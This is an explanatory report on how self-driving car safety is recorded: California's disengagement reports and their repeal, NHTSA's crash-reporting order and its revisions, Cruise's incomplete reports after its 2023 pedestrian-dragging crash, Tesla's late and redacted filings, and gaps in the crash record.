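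Even Waymo's 2018 figure was less certain than it looked. Consumer Watchdog calculated one takeover every 16,447 miles for that year, a better rate than Waymo itself reported. The group counted 76 takeovers by test drivers, whereas Waymo's rate implies about 113 disengagements over the same distance. Consumer Watchdog may have left out the cases in which the software handed over control. If so, the group and Waymo calculated rates almost 50% apart from the same filing without disagreeing about any event.

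Vogt had published his criticism in January 2020, a few weeks before the results. He called it "a myth" that the reports were useful for tracking progress, according to a news report reposted in The White Viking's *Tech news 18* (2020). He explained that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other road users. Cruise's next figures support his criticism, though he may not have intended them to. The company reported 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of 2019 and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second half, so its average distance per disengagement rose from 7,635 miles to 20,110. Cruise credited both upgrades and revised testing procedures, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, but nobody outside the company could say how much each contributed.

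In February 2021 Cruise was quoting its disengagement rate again. The Robot Report noted that the company's blog announced an average of one "reportable disengagement" every 28,520 miles in 2020, and one every 60,000-plus miles in the second half of the year. Companies that thought the number meaningless still had a reason to publish a good one, because customers, investors and regulators read it.

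### The case for the measure, and its repeal

Despite its faults, the disengagement rate was for years one of the few public measures available. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* described the 2016 filings as "a unique glimpse" of how much companies were testing, where, and what was going wrong. The filings showed that Waymo had driven over 95% of the state's automated test miles and accounted for 124 of the 2,578 disengagements. The Robot Report called the rates the best information available without a standard test.

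The disengagement rate was most useful for following one company over time. Cruise went from 5,205 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 12,221 in 2019 and 28,520 in 2020. A rise sustained over several years in the same city is decent evidence that something improved, but it doesn't show how much. After a jump like Apple's or Baidu's, readers should first ask how the company counted disengagements and which roads it drove on. When The Robot Report compared 2018 with 2019, it warned that a company might have become more or less cautious between the two years and readers would have no way of knowing.

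The California DMV never endorsed the league tables, and when it released the 2019 results, it said the reports were "not intended to compare one company with another" or to support broad conclusions about technology. In 2019, two motorists' associations had asked it to make companies report more consistently, for instance by sorting causes into categories, so that the public could compare companies and follow them over time. The DMV replied that its form already had the specificity they wanted, but each company went on describing causes in its own words.

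In April 2025 the California DMV proposed rules that would have expanded disengagement reporting and made it monthly. Waymo estimated that the whole package would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, and cited the monthly reports as one reason. By December the DMV had changed its position. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says that the industry was "collectively opposed" to the expansion and that the department supported the companies' request to drop the reports altogether. The rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026 repealed the reporting requirement.

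The companies argued that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that have little to do with safety, and that mature fleets have better evidence, such as their crash rates relative to human drivers. They also argued that disengagements largely duplicate two other categories in the new rules, system failures and immobilizations. The California DMV accepted that disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the three categories, and wrote that it no longer considered them the most meaningful measure.

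The first argument is a strong case against miles per disengagement, but a weaker one against the disengagement reports. The old rule's text excluded routine takeovers, and the DMV could have enforced that exclusion or asked companies to label precautionary takeovers separately.

The DMV gave the best answer to the second argument when it rejected Waymo's proposal to base reporting on how a fleet's crashes compare with those of human drivers. The department said such comparisons "would privilege large fleets" and reveal little about small ones. A newcomer with 50,000 test miles may have no crashes to analyse. It will have far more takeovers, and these are probably the earliest evidence of what its software gets wrong.

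The categories also overlap less than the companies claimed. At the water main, the car's software misjudged some cones, and a driver intervened in time. The car did not break down or get stuck. Under the new rules, the company has to report that takeover only if it decides that a system failure prompted the driver to intervene. The company therefore keeps much the same discretion it had in interpreting the word "requires".

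## What makes a crash reportable

If the safety driver at the water main had taken over a second later, the car might have crushed one of the cones. The company would then have had to file a crash report, whatever it thought of the takeover. Crash rules leave companies less room for judgement than the disengagement rule did, because an impact usually leaves marks and often involves a second party who can complain. But a crash still has to meet several criteria before it enters the public record.

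### California's form

From 2014, California required companies with a testing permit to send the DMV a form called OL 316 within ten days of any collision on a public road that damaged property or injured or killed someone. There was no minimum for the damage, so a scratched bumper counted. Companies had to report a collision regardless of who caused it or whether the ADS was on, which is why Song and colleagues had to set aside 65 of the early reports.

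Until April 2026, however, the exemption for deployment permits applied here too. A company had to file the form if a bus scraped its robotaxi on a test run, but not if someone was seriously injured in a crash while the robotaxi was carrying paying passengers under a deployment permit. Some companies reported such crashes anyway, so the DMV's totals for those years probably include both required and voluntary reports.

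### The federal tests

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under its legal power to demand reports from any person in the search for safety defects, but the order binds only the companies that NHTSA lists and formally serves. The first list included Ford, Tesla and Waymo, as well as the phone company Verizon and a bus authority in Livermore, California. By May 2026 the list had 106 names. A start-up that NHTSA has not listed does not have to file federal reports, however many cars it runs, and neither do car owners or dealers. A listed company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

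The order defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle does not have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the crash counts as involving the robotaxi as soon as someone alleges that its braking contributed.

The company's deadline runs from the day it has notice of the crash, which may be well after the crash. Notice means information from any source in any form, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company hasn't verified it. Robotaxi operators tend to have detailed data on their own cars and can report quickly. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that the maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 driver assistance may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets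 in touch.

The automation must also have been on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. At 30 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds. If the rule covered only crashes in which the system was on at impact, companies could leave out every crash in which it switched off just beforehand, as Pony.ai's did less than 2.5 seconds before its car hit the road divider. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice seeking to renew the order, NHTSA defended the 30 seconds as allowing for the handover between system and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control. Since 2023 the rule has also covered failed attempts to switch the system on. A driver might press the button, fail to notice that the system is still off, and let go of the wheel.

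### Three versions of the order

A crash's severity determines how quickly the company must report it, and sometimes whether it must report at all. NHTSA has changed this part of the order the most. The first amendment, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), only moved filing to a new website, so in practice there have been three sets of rules.

Under the 2021 rules, a company had one day to report a crash if anyone died or went to hospital, if an airbag inflated, if a vehicle needed towing, or if the crash involved a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. An update was due on the tenth day. These triggers applied to both ADS and Level 2 crashes. Companies had to include every other ADS crash, however slight, in a report due on the 15th of the following month. Level 2 crashes that met none of the triggers have never been reportable.

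Companies disliked reporting minor crashes, particularly tow-aways. They argued that a test car might need towing for reasons unrelated to the severity of the crash, according to a law firm's summary, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave them five days to report a crash with a tow-away or an inflated airbag, provided that nobody died or went to hospital and no vulnerable road user was involved. It kept the one-day deadline for the rest.

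NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes speculation early that year that the new administration would repeal it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, gives companies five days to report any serious crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that the one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA itself often took several days to follow up, and companies tended to contact it directly after a particularly serious crash, so the longer deadline seems to have done little harm.

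Other changes in 2025 removed some crashes from the record altogether. A tow-away no longer triggers a report for Level 2 systems, so a carmaker need not report a wrecked car if no airbag inflated, nobody went to hospital and no vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. The rule on vulnerable road users now applies only when a vehicle strikes one. Under earlier versions, if a robotaxi braked hard for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and the car behind ran into it, an allegation that the pedestrian had contributed to the crash was enough to require a report within a day.

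Whether a minor ADS crash is reportable also depends on the damage. The company must report the crash if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Otherwise, it must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

The table applies the rules to three invented events. In the first two, the car is a test vehicle with its ADS engaged. None of the three involves an injury, a pedestrian, or a cyclist.

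| Event | California form before April 2026 | Federal order, 2021 | Federal order, 2023 | Federal order, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car scrapes a kerb, doing $300 of damage to a wheel | Report within 10 days | Monthly report | Monthly report | Monthly report, because no other vehicle was involved |
| A human driver bumps the car from behind at a red light, doing $600 of damage | Report within 10 days | Monthly report | Monthly report | No report |
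| A commuter using Level 2 driver assistance crashes and an airbag inflates | No report | Report within one day, update on the tenth | Report within five days | Report within five days |

Companies must still report the kerb scrape but not the bump, even though the bump costs more. This makes sense for an agency looking for defects, since a car that hits a kerb has probably made a mistake of its own. The damage test may also exempt fewer bumps from reporting than it appears to. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, points out that even a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car fitted with ADS sensors. However, companies estimate the cost themselves, and may have to do so before anyone has repaired the car.

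NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly statement when they had no crashes to report, so a missing report can now mean either that a company had none or that it failed to file.

### What the records look like

Each row in the public spreadsheets is a report, and one crash can fill several rows. Suppose an airbag inflated in a robotaxi crash in 2022, and one company operated the car while another had developed its software. Both had to report within a day of learning about the crash and again on the tenth day. If a passenger later complained of a neck injury, both had to file another update, bringing the total to six rows. NHTSA adds a "Same Incident ID" so that readers can group the rows, but the ID may be wrong or missing if a company entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Since June 2025, only one company has had to report each crash unless another has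 materially different information.

Companies have also filed Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. These mistakes can distort comparisons because the order has always been stricter about ADS. If a carmaker files its Level 2 airbag crashes under ADS, self-driving cars will seem to have more severe crashes than they do. A separate file holds the crashes for which the company did not report which kind of system was engaged.

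The form has fields for facts such as the type of road, the object struck and the car's movement before the crash. The order of events, and often the reason the car had stopped, appear only in a narrative that the company writes in its own words and can ask NHTSA to redact. Anyone who wants to know what kinds of crashes these were has to read the narratives. NHTSA's analysts read them for the 1,493 crashes in Wiacek's study, which covers four years, but the agency now expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year. *Rise of the machines*, a study by insurance researchers who also coded narratives, concluded that the method is unsustainable as fleets grow.

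### Why the automated car is usually the one struck

In most of the light-vehicle crashes Wiacek analysed, another vehicle ran into the automated one. The counts include some crashes that happened after a safety driver had taken over.

| Crash type | Share of 1,437 light-vehicle crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | Another vehicle struck the automated one in 97% |
| Sideswipe or angle, same direction | 21% | Another vehicle struck the automated one in 94% |
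| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | Another vehicle or object backed into the automated one in 67% |
| Forward impact, no other moving vehicle | 10% | The automated vehicle mostly hit stationary objects; 15% involved a pedestrian or animal and 8% a parked vehicle |
| All others | 18% | Mainly sideswipes with oncoming traffic and collisions at crossings and turns |

The pattern is older than the large driverless fleets, since Song and colleagues had already found it in California's crashes up to 2019.

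The reporting rules explain part of this. Two human drivers who touch bumpers at a light may look at the scratch and drive off, and nobody records the crash. A robotaxi company has sensor data from the same kind of crash and, until June 2025, had to report it to NHTSA.

The cars also seem to be good at not hitting others, which raises the share of their crashes in which they are the ones struck. *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Suppose human drivers are in 100 rear-end crashes over some distance, striking another vehicle in 50 and being struck in 50. With Waymo's reductions, those numbers become 4.5 and 30. The car is then struck in 87% of its rear-end crashes, even though it is struck less often than human drivers are. A high share of crashes from behind is therefore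 no sign that self-driving cars get hit from behind more often.

The self-driving cars may still share the blame for some of these crashes. In rear-end crashes where the struck car had no safety driver, that car was standing still in 78% of cases, moving at a lower constant speed in 13% and slowing down in 9%. Sudden braking may have contributed to more crashes than the 9% suggests, because a car that had braked to a halt a second earlier may also count as standing still, and the driver behind would have had the same trouble stopping.

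Where a self-driving car stops can matter as much as how it stops. Among sideswipes in which another vehicle struck a car with no safety driver, the car was stopped in 43% and picking up passengers in another 24%. If a robotaxi waits for its passenger in a traffic lane and a van scrapes it, an insurer may well blame the van driver, but an engineer would still want to know why the robotaxi stopped there. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, and under the order, whether a crash is reportable does not depend on who was at fault.

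Crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle are rarer and probably more useful for finding defects. In six of the twelve rear-end crashes of this kind, the car had no safety driver. In the other six, a safety driver had deliberately taken over before the impact, perhaps because the car was already too close to the one in front. Those six would have been excluded if reports were required only when the automation was engaged at the moment of impact. The 144 forward impacts are another obvious place to look for defects, since there was usually no other driver to blame.

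Wiacek's data end in June 2025, when the third version of the order took effect. Companies no longer have to report the least costly collisions in which another driver hits the automated car, so the share of reported crashes in which the automated car is struck should fall even if nothing changes on the road. Anyone who compares the two periods could wrongly conclude that the cars are hitting other things more often. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, presented descriptive statistics on the same 1,493 crashes and stated that she was making no safety claims.

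### The fight over renewal

A US agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from companies. Nobody has to respond to a request that lacks a valid approval number. On March 6, 2023, OMB approved the order's reports for three years. NHTSA published a notice seeking an extension two days before that period ended. By May 2026 it was asking for a "reinstatement", the usual term when an approval has lapsed.

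Most of the fourteen comments supported three more years. Supporters included AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle administrators, and Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing and advocacy group. The IIHS also wanted companies to report their mileage.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposed renewing the order in its current form. It said it would support a national data system if states and cities could no longer demand separate reports. Otherwise, it wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the order, exclude minor damage, and count five business days instead of five calendar days. It also proposed cutting the 30-second window to five seconds, to match a UN regulation used in Europe. A five-second window would still have covered the Pony.ai crash, but not a crash in which the driver took control eight seconds before impact and was still working out what the car had been doing.

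The Alliance's best argument was that a carmaker has to review every crash it hears about to find the few that are reportable. It was replying to NHTSA's workload estimate, which allowed two hours for each report and came to 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The estimate doesn't appear to include the time spent reviewing crashes. Under older rules on defect claims, carmakers had sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. They will have more to review as Level 2 features spread, since roughly half of new cars offered them by the 2025 model year.

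The case for dropping Level 2 reporting altogether is weaker. The Alliance argued that NHTSA would still have consumer complaints and the reports it receives under the older rules. But carmakers file those reports only quarterly and include a death only if someone has already alleged a defect. The reports also don't identify which cars had Level 2 or an ADS. NHTSA replied that it had used Level 2 crash reports filed under the order in many investigations.

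Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to strengthen the order by limiting redaction and closing a gap in the definition of notice. Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, from a social media post two weeks after it happened. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to find and report their crashes.

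NHTSA answered that "notice" already covers information from any source. That doesn't meet the objection, because a company can comply by reporting the information it receives and still choose not to collect data it could learn more from. Requiring carmakers to collect that data would cost them money, but without a requirement, a company that monitors its cars closely will report more crashes than one that doesn't, even if its system is no worse.

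NHTSA left the order unchanged and sent the renewal to OMB. It described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and said it had not designed the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It rejected requests for mileage, near misses and independent verification of reports on the same grounds. This position is coherent, because an agency looking for defects can follow up on a single odd crash without knowing how far the fleet has driven.

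The current version of the order is due to expire in April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, and would have to consult the public on a draft. The carmakers had asked for that formal process, but it may not bring the lighter duties they want. According to Sidley's summary, the agency's 2025 plans left open expanding what companies must report.

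## How reports arrive late, incomplete or blacked out

A crash that clearly meets the reporting criteria can still be missing from the record or misleadingly described in it. The car has to detect the crash, the company has to learn of it, staff have to classify it, someone has to write the narrative, the company has to file the report, and the regulator has to publish it. Each of these steps has gone wrong at least once, and Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had trouble with several of them after a single crash.

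### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a pedestrian crossing Market Street in San Francisco against a red light stopped partway across. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. The Nissan driver fled. The robotaxi then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

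Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately before the first impact. But the car misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact. According to the summary Cruise published, this led the software to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in the car's map contributed, because it kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane.

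The software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet while pulling over. According to Luu's published notes on the outside review of Cruise's conduct, the car stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software mistook the resulting difference in wheel speeds for a failed speed sensor. The car had detected a crash but misidentified its type, and it never detected that a person was underneath.

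### What Cruise knew by morning

The law firm Quinn Emanuel conducted the outside review, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, so the public can see in unusual detail how the company handled this crash internally.

Three minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the woman. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed the car had moved. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures on the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. A 45-second video that included the dragging was ready at 2:14 am, but the system didn't alert staff until 6:28, when it had finished processing all the car's data. An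 engineer had already worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 am. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators later that morning.

Cruise's incident team first graded the crash, the worst in the company's history, as a minor collision and took nearly two hours to raise it to the highest level. The car was running under a deployment permit from the state DMV, so Cruise's legal staff decided that they did not have to send the agency its collision form, OL 316, which includes a narrative of the crash. They were probably right under the rules of the time.

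Cruise's leaders spent much of the night on the news coverage, which wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. The communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The team did not yet know this was wrong, but Luu notes that it kept giving reporters the statement after its senior members had learned that the car had dragged her.

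### What Cruise told its regulators

The table lists Cruise's main disclosures to public bodies.

| Date and time | Recipient | What Cruise provided | The drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 10:05 am | San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Cruise did not mention it |
| October 3, 10:30 am | NHTSA | Spoken summary and a video that kept freezing | Cruise did not mention it, and the video did not play that far |
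| October 3, 11:30 am | DMV and highway patrol | Spoken summary and a video, though the two sides dispute which one | Cruise did not mention it |
| October 3, 1:40 pm | NHTSA | Full video, by upload | Visible |
| October 3, 2:37 pm | NHTSA | One-day report | Omitted |
| October 3, 3:30 pm | City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, without problems | Officials noticed it and asked questions |
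| October 11 | NHTSA | Ten-day report | Omitted |
| October 13 | DMV | Full video, by upload | Visible |
| November 3 | NHTSA | Updated report | Described |

Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", then answer questions. At the NHTSA meeting, the presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. DMV officials say the footage they saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting remembered the full video being played, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, perhaps with the crucial part frozen or blank, but said this hardly mattered because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV that the car dragged the woman.

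After the DMV meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". About two hours later, Cruise filed its one-day report, which did not mention that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had written the narrative, and the deputy general counsel, who did know, had approved his draft that morning. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and deleted a line saying the robotaxi was undamaged, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

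The paralegal could decide on his own whether there was anything new for the ten-day report. He asked three colleagues for updates, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took him to mean there were no updates at all. He also found nothing new in the company's incident database. He filed the old narrative and stated that there were no updates, although Forbes had published a story about the dragging five days earlier.

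Some employees told the lawyers they thought the form asked only about the collision itself. That reading is hard to defend, because the instructions ask for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The employee who had set up Cruise's federal reporting was on holiday at the time, and believed the dragging belonged in the report. Cruise added it in November, after GM pressed for a fuller account.

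### The suspension, the settlements and the question of intent

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped all driving nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 26, 2024 imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise and required the company to report every 90 days on its mileage by zip code, its software updates and its cars' traffic violations. Cruise had reviewed its earlier reports and amended four others because they lacked details of what the automated driving system had done. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

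Cruise settled a criminal charge in November 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise met its obligations for three years.

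Quinn Emanuel had reached a milder conclusion ten months earlier. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise accepted these findings and said it was "profoundly remorseful". It parted with nine employees, including leaders in its legal and government affairs teams, and its chief executive also left.

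The best evidence for Cruise is that it sent NHTSA the full video an hour before it filed the report that left out the drag, which a company trying to hide the drag would hardly have done. But the lawyers who did the review had Cruise and GM as clients, and they did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, also pointed out that they said nothing about GM's internal discussions. Cruise settled the later criminal charge, so no court tested it.

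NHTSA's staff could see the drag on video within hours, but anyone relying on the written reports would not have learned of it until the November update. Cruise could have filed the same false report without any dishonesty, because it let someone who had not seen the evidence write it.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting, AQ25002, on August 19, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, though most of those crashes required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning about them. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

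NHTSA attached a list of 123 reports to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). It asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, because the reporting deadline starts then. If a data system failure keeps a company from learning of a crash for six months, the company can still report it on time. Tesla had given "Internal Data Process Review" as its source for some of the crashes, and NHTSA asked what employees had done to find them.

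The agency also asked for a history of outages since August 2021 and for details of in-car communication modules that might not have worked as designed. Tesla had found that some datasets were not feeding into its reports and had begun searching the backlog, and NHTSA asked whether it had finished.

NHTSA sent Tesla the first version of these questions on September 25, 2025, and a revised version on October 10. In September, it told Tesla to list every reportable crash it knew of from consumer claims but had not reported. In October, it dropped that demand and instead asked how Tesla handled such claims, particularly when the car's data did not support them. This question was weaker, because a company can describe a sound procedure without revealing how many crashes it missed. But in October NHTSA also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked Tesla to explain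 why it had not reported the crash. Tesla had reportedly blamed a drunk driver, which alone would not have excused it from filing a report.

Tesla's answers were due by November 21, 2025. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the audit or announced a penalty. The law allows fines of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, but Cruise's $1.5 million penalty is a more realistic guide to what a company might pay.

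### Severe crashes that send no data

A carmaker usually learns of a crash remotely when the car records it and sends the data over a mobile network. To do this, the car needs a working computer, modem and antenna, as well as power and a signal. If a violent impact or a fire destroys any of the equipment before the data are sent, the company receives nothing. Unless its system flags cars that suddenly stop transmitting, it can't tell the wreck from a car parked in an underground garage.

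Unlike most gaps in crash records, which affect minor crashes, missing vehicle data affects the worst ones. Suppose a carmaker's vehicles have 1,000 minor crashes and 20 fatal ones with driver assistance on, and that data arrives from 98% of the minor crashes but only 60% of the fatal ones. The company's data would omit 20 minor crashes and 8 fatal ones, which is less than 3% of all the crashes but 40% of the fatal ones. Police, relatives or lawyers may tell the company about some of those eight fatal crashes, perhaps months later.

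Tesla's safety report acknowledges in general terms that poor connectivity and damage to a car's communication systems may prevent it from capturing some events. In a letter to NHTSA, two senators wrote that data had reportedly failed to arrive in multiple fatal crashes, citing the safety researcher Phillip Koopman (Senator Markey's office, 2026). That evidence is second-hand and gives no rate, but the mechanism is plausible.

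NHTSA's audit may not show how often this happens. The agency asked Tesla about faulty communication modules but expressly excluded those damaged in the crash itself. It also asked Tesla to name any data source that might be incomplete "for any reason", which Tesla could choose to read as covering crash damage.

### Tesla's blacked-out narratives

The public can learn very little from a complete, on-time report if the company redacts it. Until May 2026, Tesla was the only company that blacked out every narrative in its ADS crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla then refiled all 17 of its robotaxi reports with readable narratives. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a Tesla employee on board as a safety monitor.

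| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user struck the Tesla | 8 | Drivers ran into it from behind at lights and a stop sign, and a bus sideswiped it |
| The ADS drove into something stationary | 6 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck and an electrical pole |
| A remote driver hit something stationary | 2 | A metal fence and a construction barricade |
| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 | The dog ran off afterwards |

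The Tesla was stationary in six of the eight crashes where another road user struck it. In a seventh, it was moving at 2 mph while giving way when an SUV hit it from behind, and the safety monitor later sought hospital treatment. This was the most serious injury in the 17 crashes. Counting crashes alone had therefore made Tesla's ADS look worse than it was, and Tesla's redactions had kept its critics from seeing this.

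The narratives also showed that remote drivers had caused two Tesla robotaxi crashes after the software got stuck. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and the safety monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that most robotaxi companies have remote staff advise the software rather than drive. Tesla filed both crashes as ones with the ADS engaged, so without the narratives an analyst would probably have counted them as software errors.

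Tesla redacts almost every narrative in its reports of crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in the federal Level 2 data, about 85% of the total for all companies. That share doesn't show that Tesla's system is more dangerous, since its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance on than any other company's.

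### The arguments over confidentiality

US law lets companies keep confidential commercial information out of public records. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for data on eight reported crashes, Tesla argued that publication would help competitors by revealing what its software can do, which data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. This is a reasonable case for withholding detailed logs, since a rival could learn a lot from second-by-second data on what the software detected and how it responded. A company may also write more frankly to a regulator if plaintiffs' lawyers can't read everything it submits.

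The case for withholding a short narrative is much weaker. The 17 released accounts mostly say where the Tesla was, what it touched and how fast it was going, which a bystander could have described. Waymo, Zoox and other competitors had been publishing longer accounts all along. Withholding the software version is easier to justify, because competitors might use it to follow Tesla's progress, but outsiders also need it to judge updates.

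NHTSA's investigators receive the full report, but the public sees only the redacted version, so outsiders cannot check the company's account or NHTSA's response to it. In their letter, the senators noted that NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether information is confidential, and asked why the agency had allowed Tesla to redact so much. NHTSA could publish the narratives and keep the technical attachments confidential. The experience of Tesla's competitors suggests that this would do companies little harm.

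### How much goes unreported

Measuring underreporting requires a second list of crashes that does not come from the company. If journalists found 50 fatal crashes with driver assistance on, and the company had reported 40 of them, that would suggest a reporting rate of about 80%. But companies also learn about crashes from the news, so they are more likely to report the crashes journalists find than other crashes. The true rate could therefore be well below 80%.

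For Level 2 systems, it is hard even to compile an independent list of crashes to check the reports against. A police officer at a wreck can see that the car is a Tesla, but usually can't tell whether driver assistance was on 20 seconds before the crash. The best evidence is generally in the car's data, which the carmaker controls. Driverless cars are easier to check because the car was clearly driving itself and the operator usually recovers it. Researchers could compare a robotaxi company's reports with police and hospital records, although minor crashes often appear in neither.

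Lambert is doing part of this work with Tesla's redacted reports, which still give the city, road, month, time, vehicle and speed before the crash. He converts the time to the local zone and compares it with police accounts in the local press until one fatal crash fits. This can reveal what happened in a crash that Tesla reported, but it can't uncover one that Tesla left out. To find an omitted crash, someone has to start with the crash and look for the report, as NHTSA did with the newspaper story about the four deaths.

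People outside the companies have exposed much of what is known to be missing from the reports. The DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. It knew about two of them only from social media, though these may not have been crashes that Cruise had to report. Lawsuits and customer complaints can also reveal missing information.

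These cases don't show how often companies file late or incomplete reports, because the 123 late Tesla reports and the handful of incomplete Cruise reports are minimum counts from companies that NHTSA had reason to examine. Press reports and videos are also more likely to cover city streets and dramatic crashes. If a driver dies alone on a rural road with driver assistance on, and the impact destroys the modem, the local paper may report an ordinary accident and the federal data may never include the crash.

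## Failures that cause no crash

The robotaxi at the burst water main could stop across the only open lane and block a fire engine that arrives behind it. If the car hit nothing and was running under a deployment permit, then before April 2026 its operator owed neither a crash report nor a disengagement report. Regulators could miss the event entirely. They could also miss an illegal U-turn, or hard braking for a shadow, if no crash followed.

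### How these failures came to light

Some of the earliest evidence of failures without crashes came from 911 calls in San Francisco. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city, citing calls about driverless cars that were blocking traffic or driving erratically. Some cars sat through many traffic light changes and others stayed for hours, according to the California State Assembly.

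The authority warned that the reported stops were probably a fraction of the total. Most reports came late at night, when few people were around to notice them, and many people wouldn't think of calling 911 about a stationary car. The reported stops clustered downtown, at intersections, on transit and cycle routes, and on the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes. That pattern may partly reflect where the cars drove and where witnesses were. The calls are good evidence that long stops happened in bad places, but not of how often they happened.

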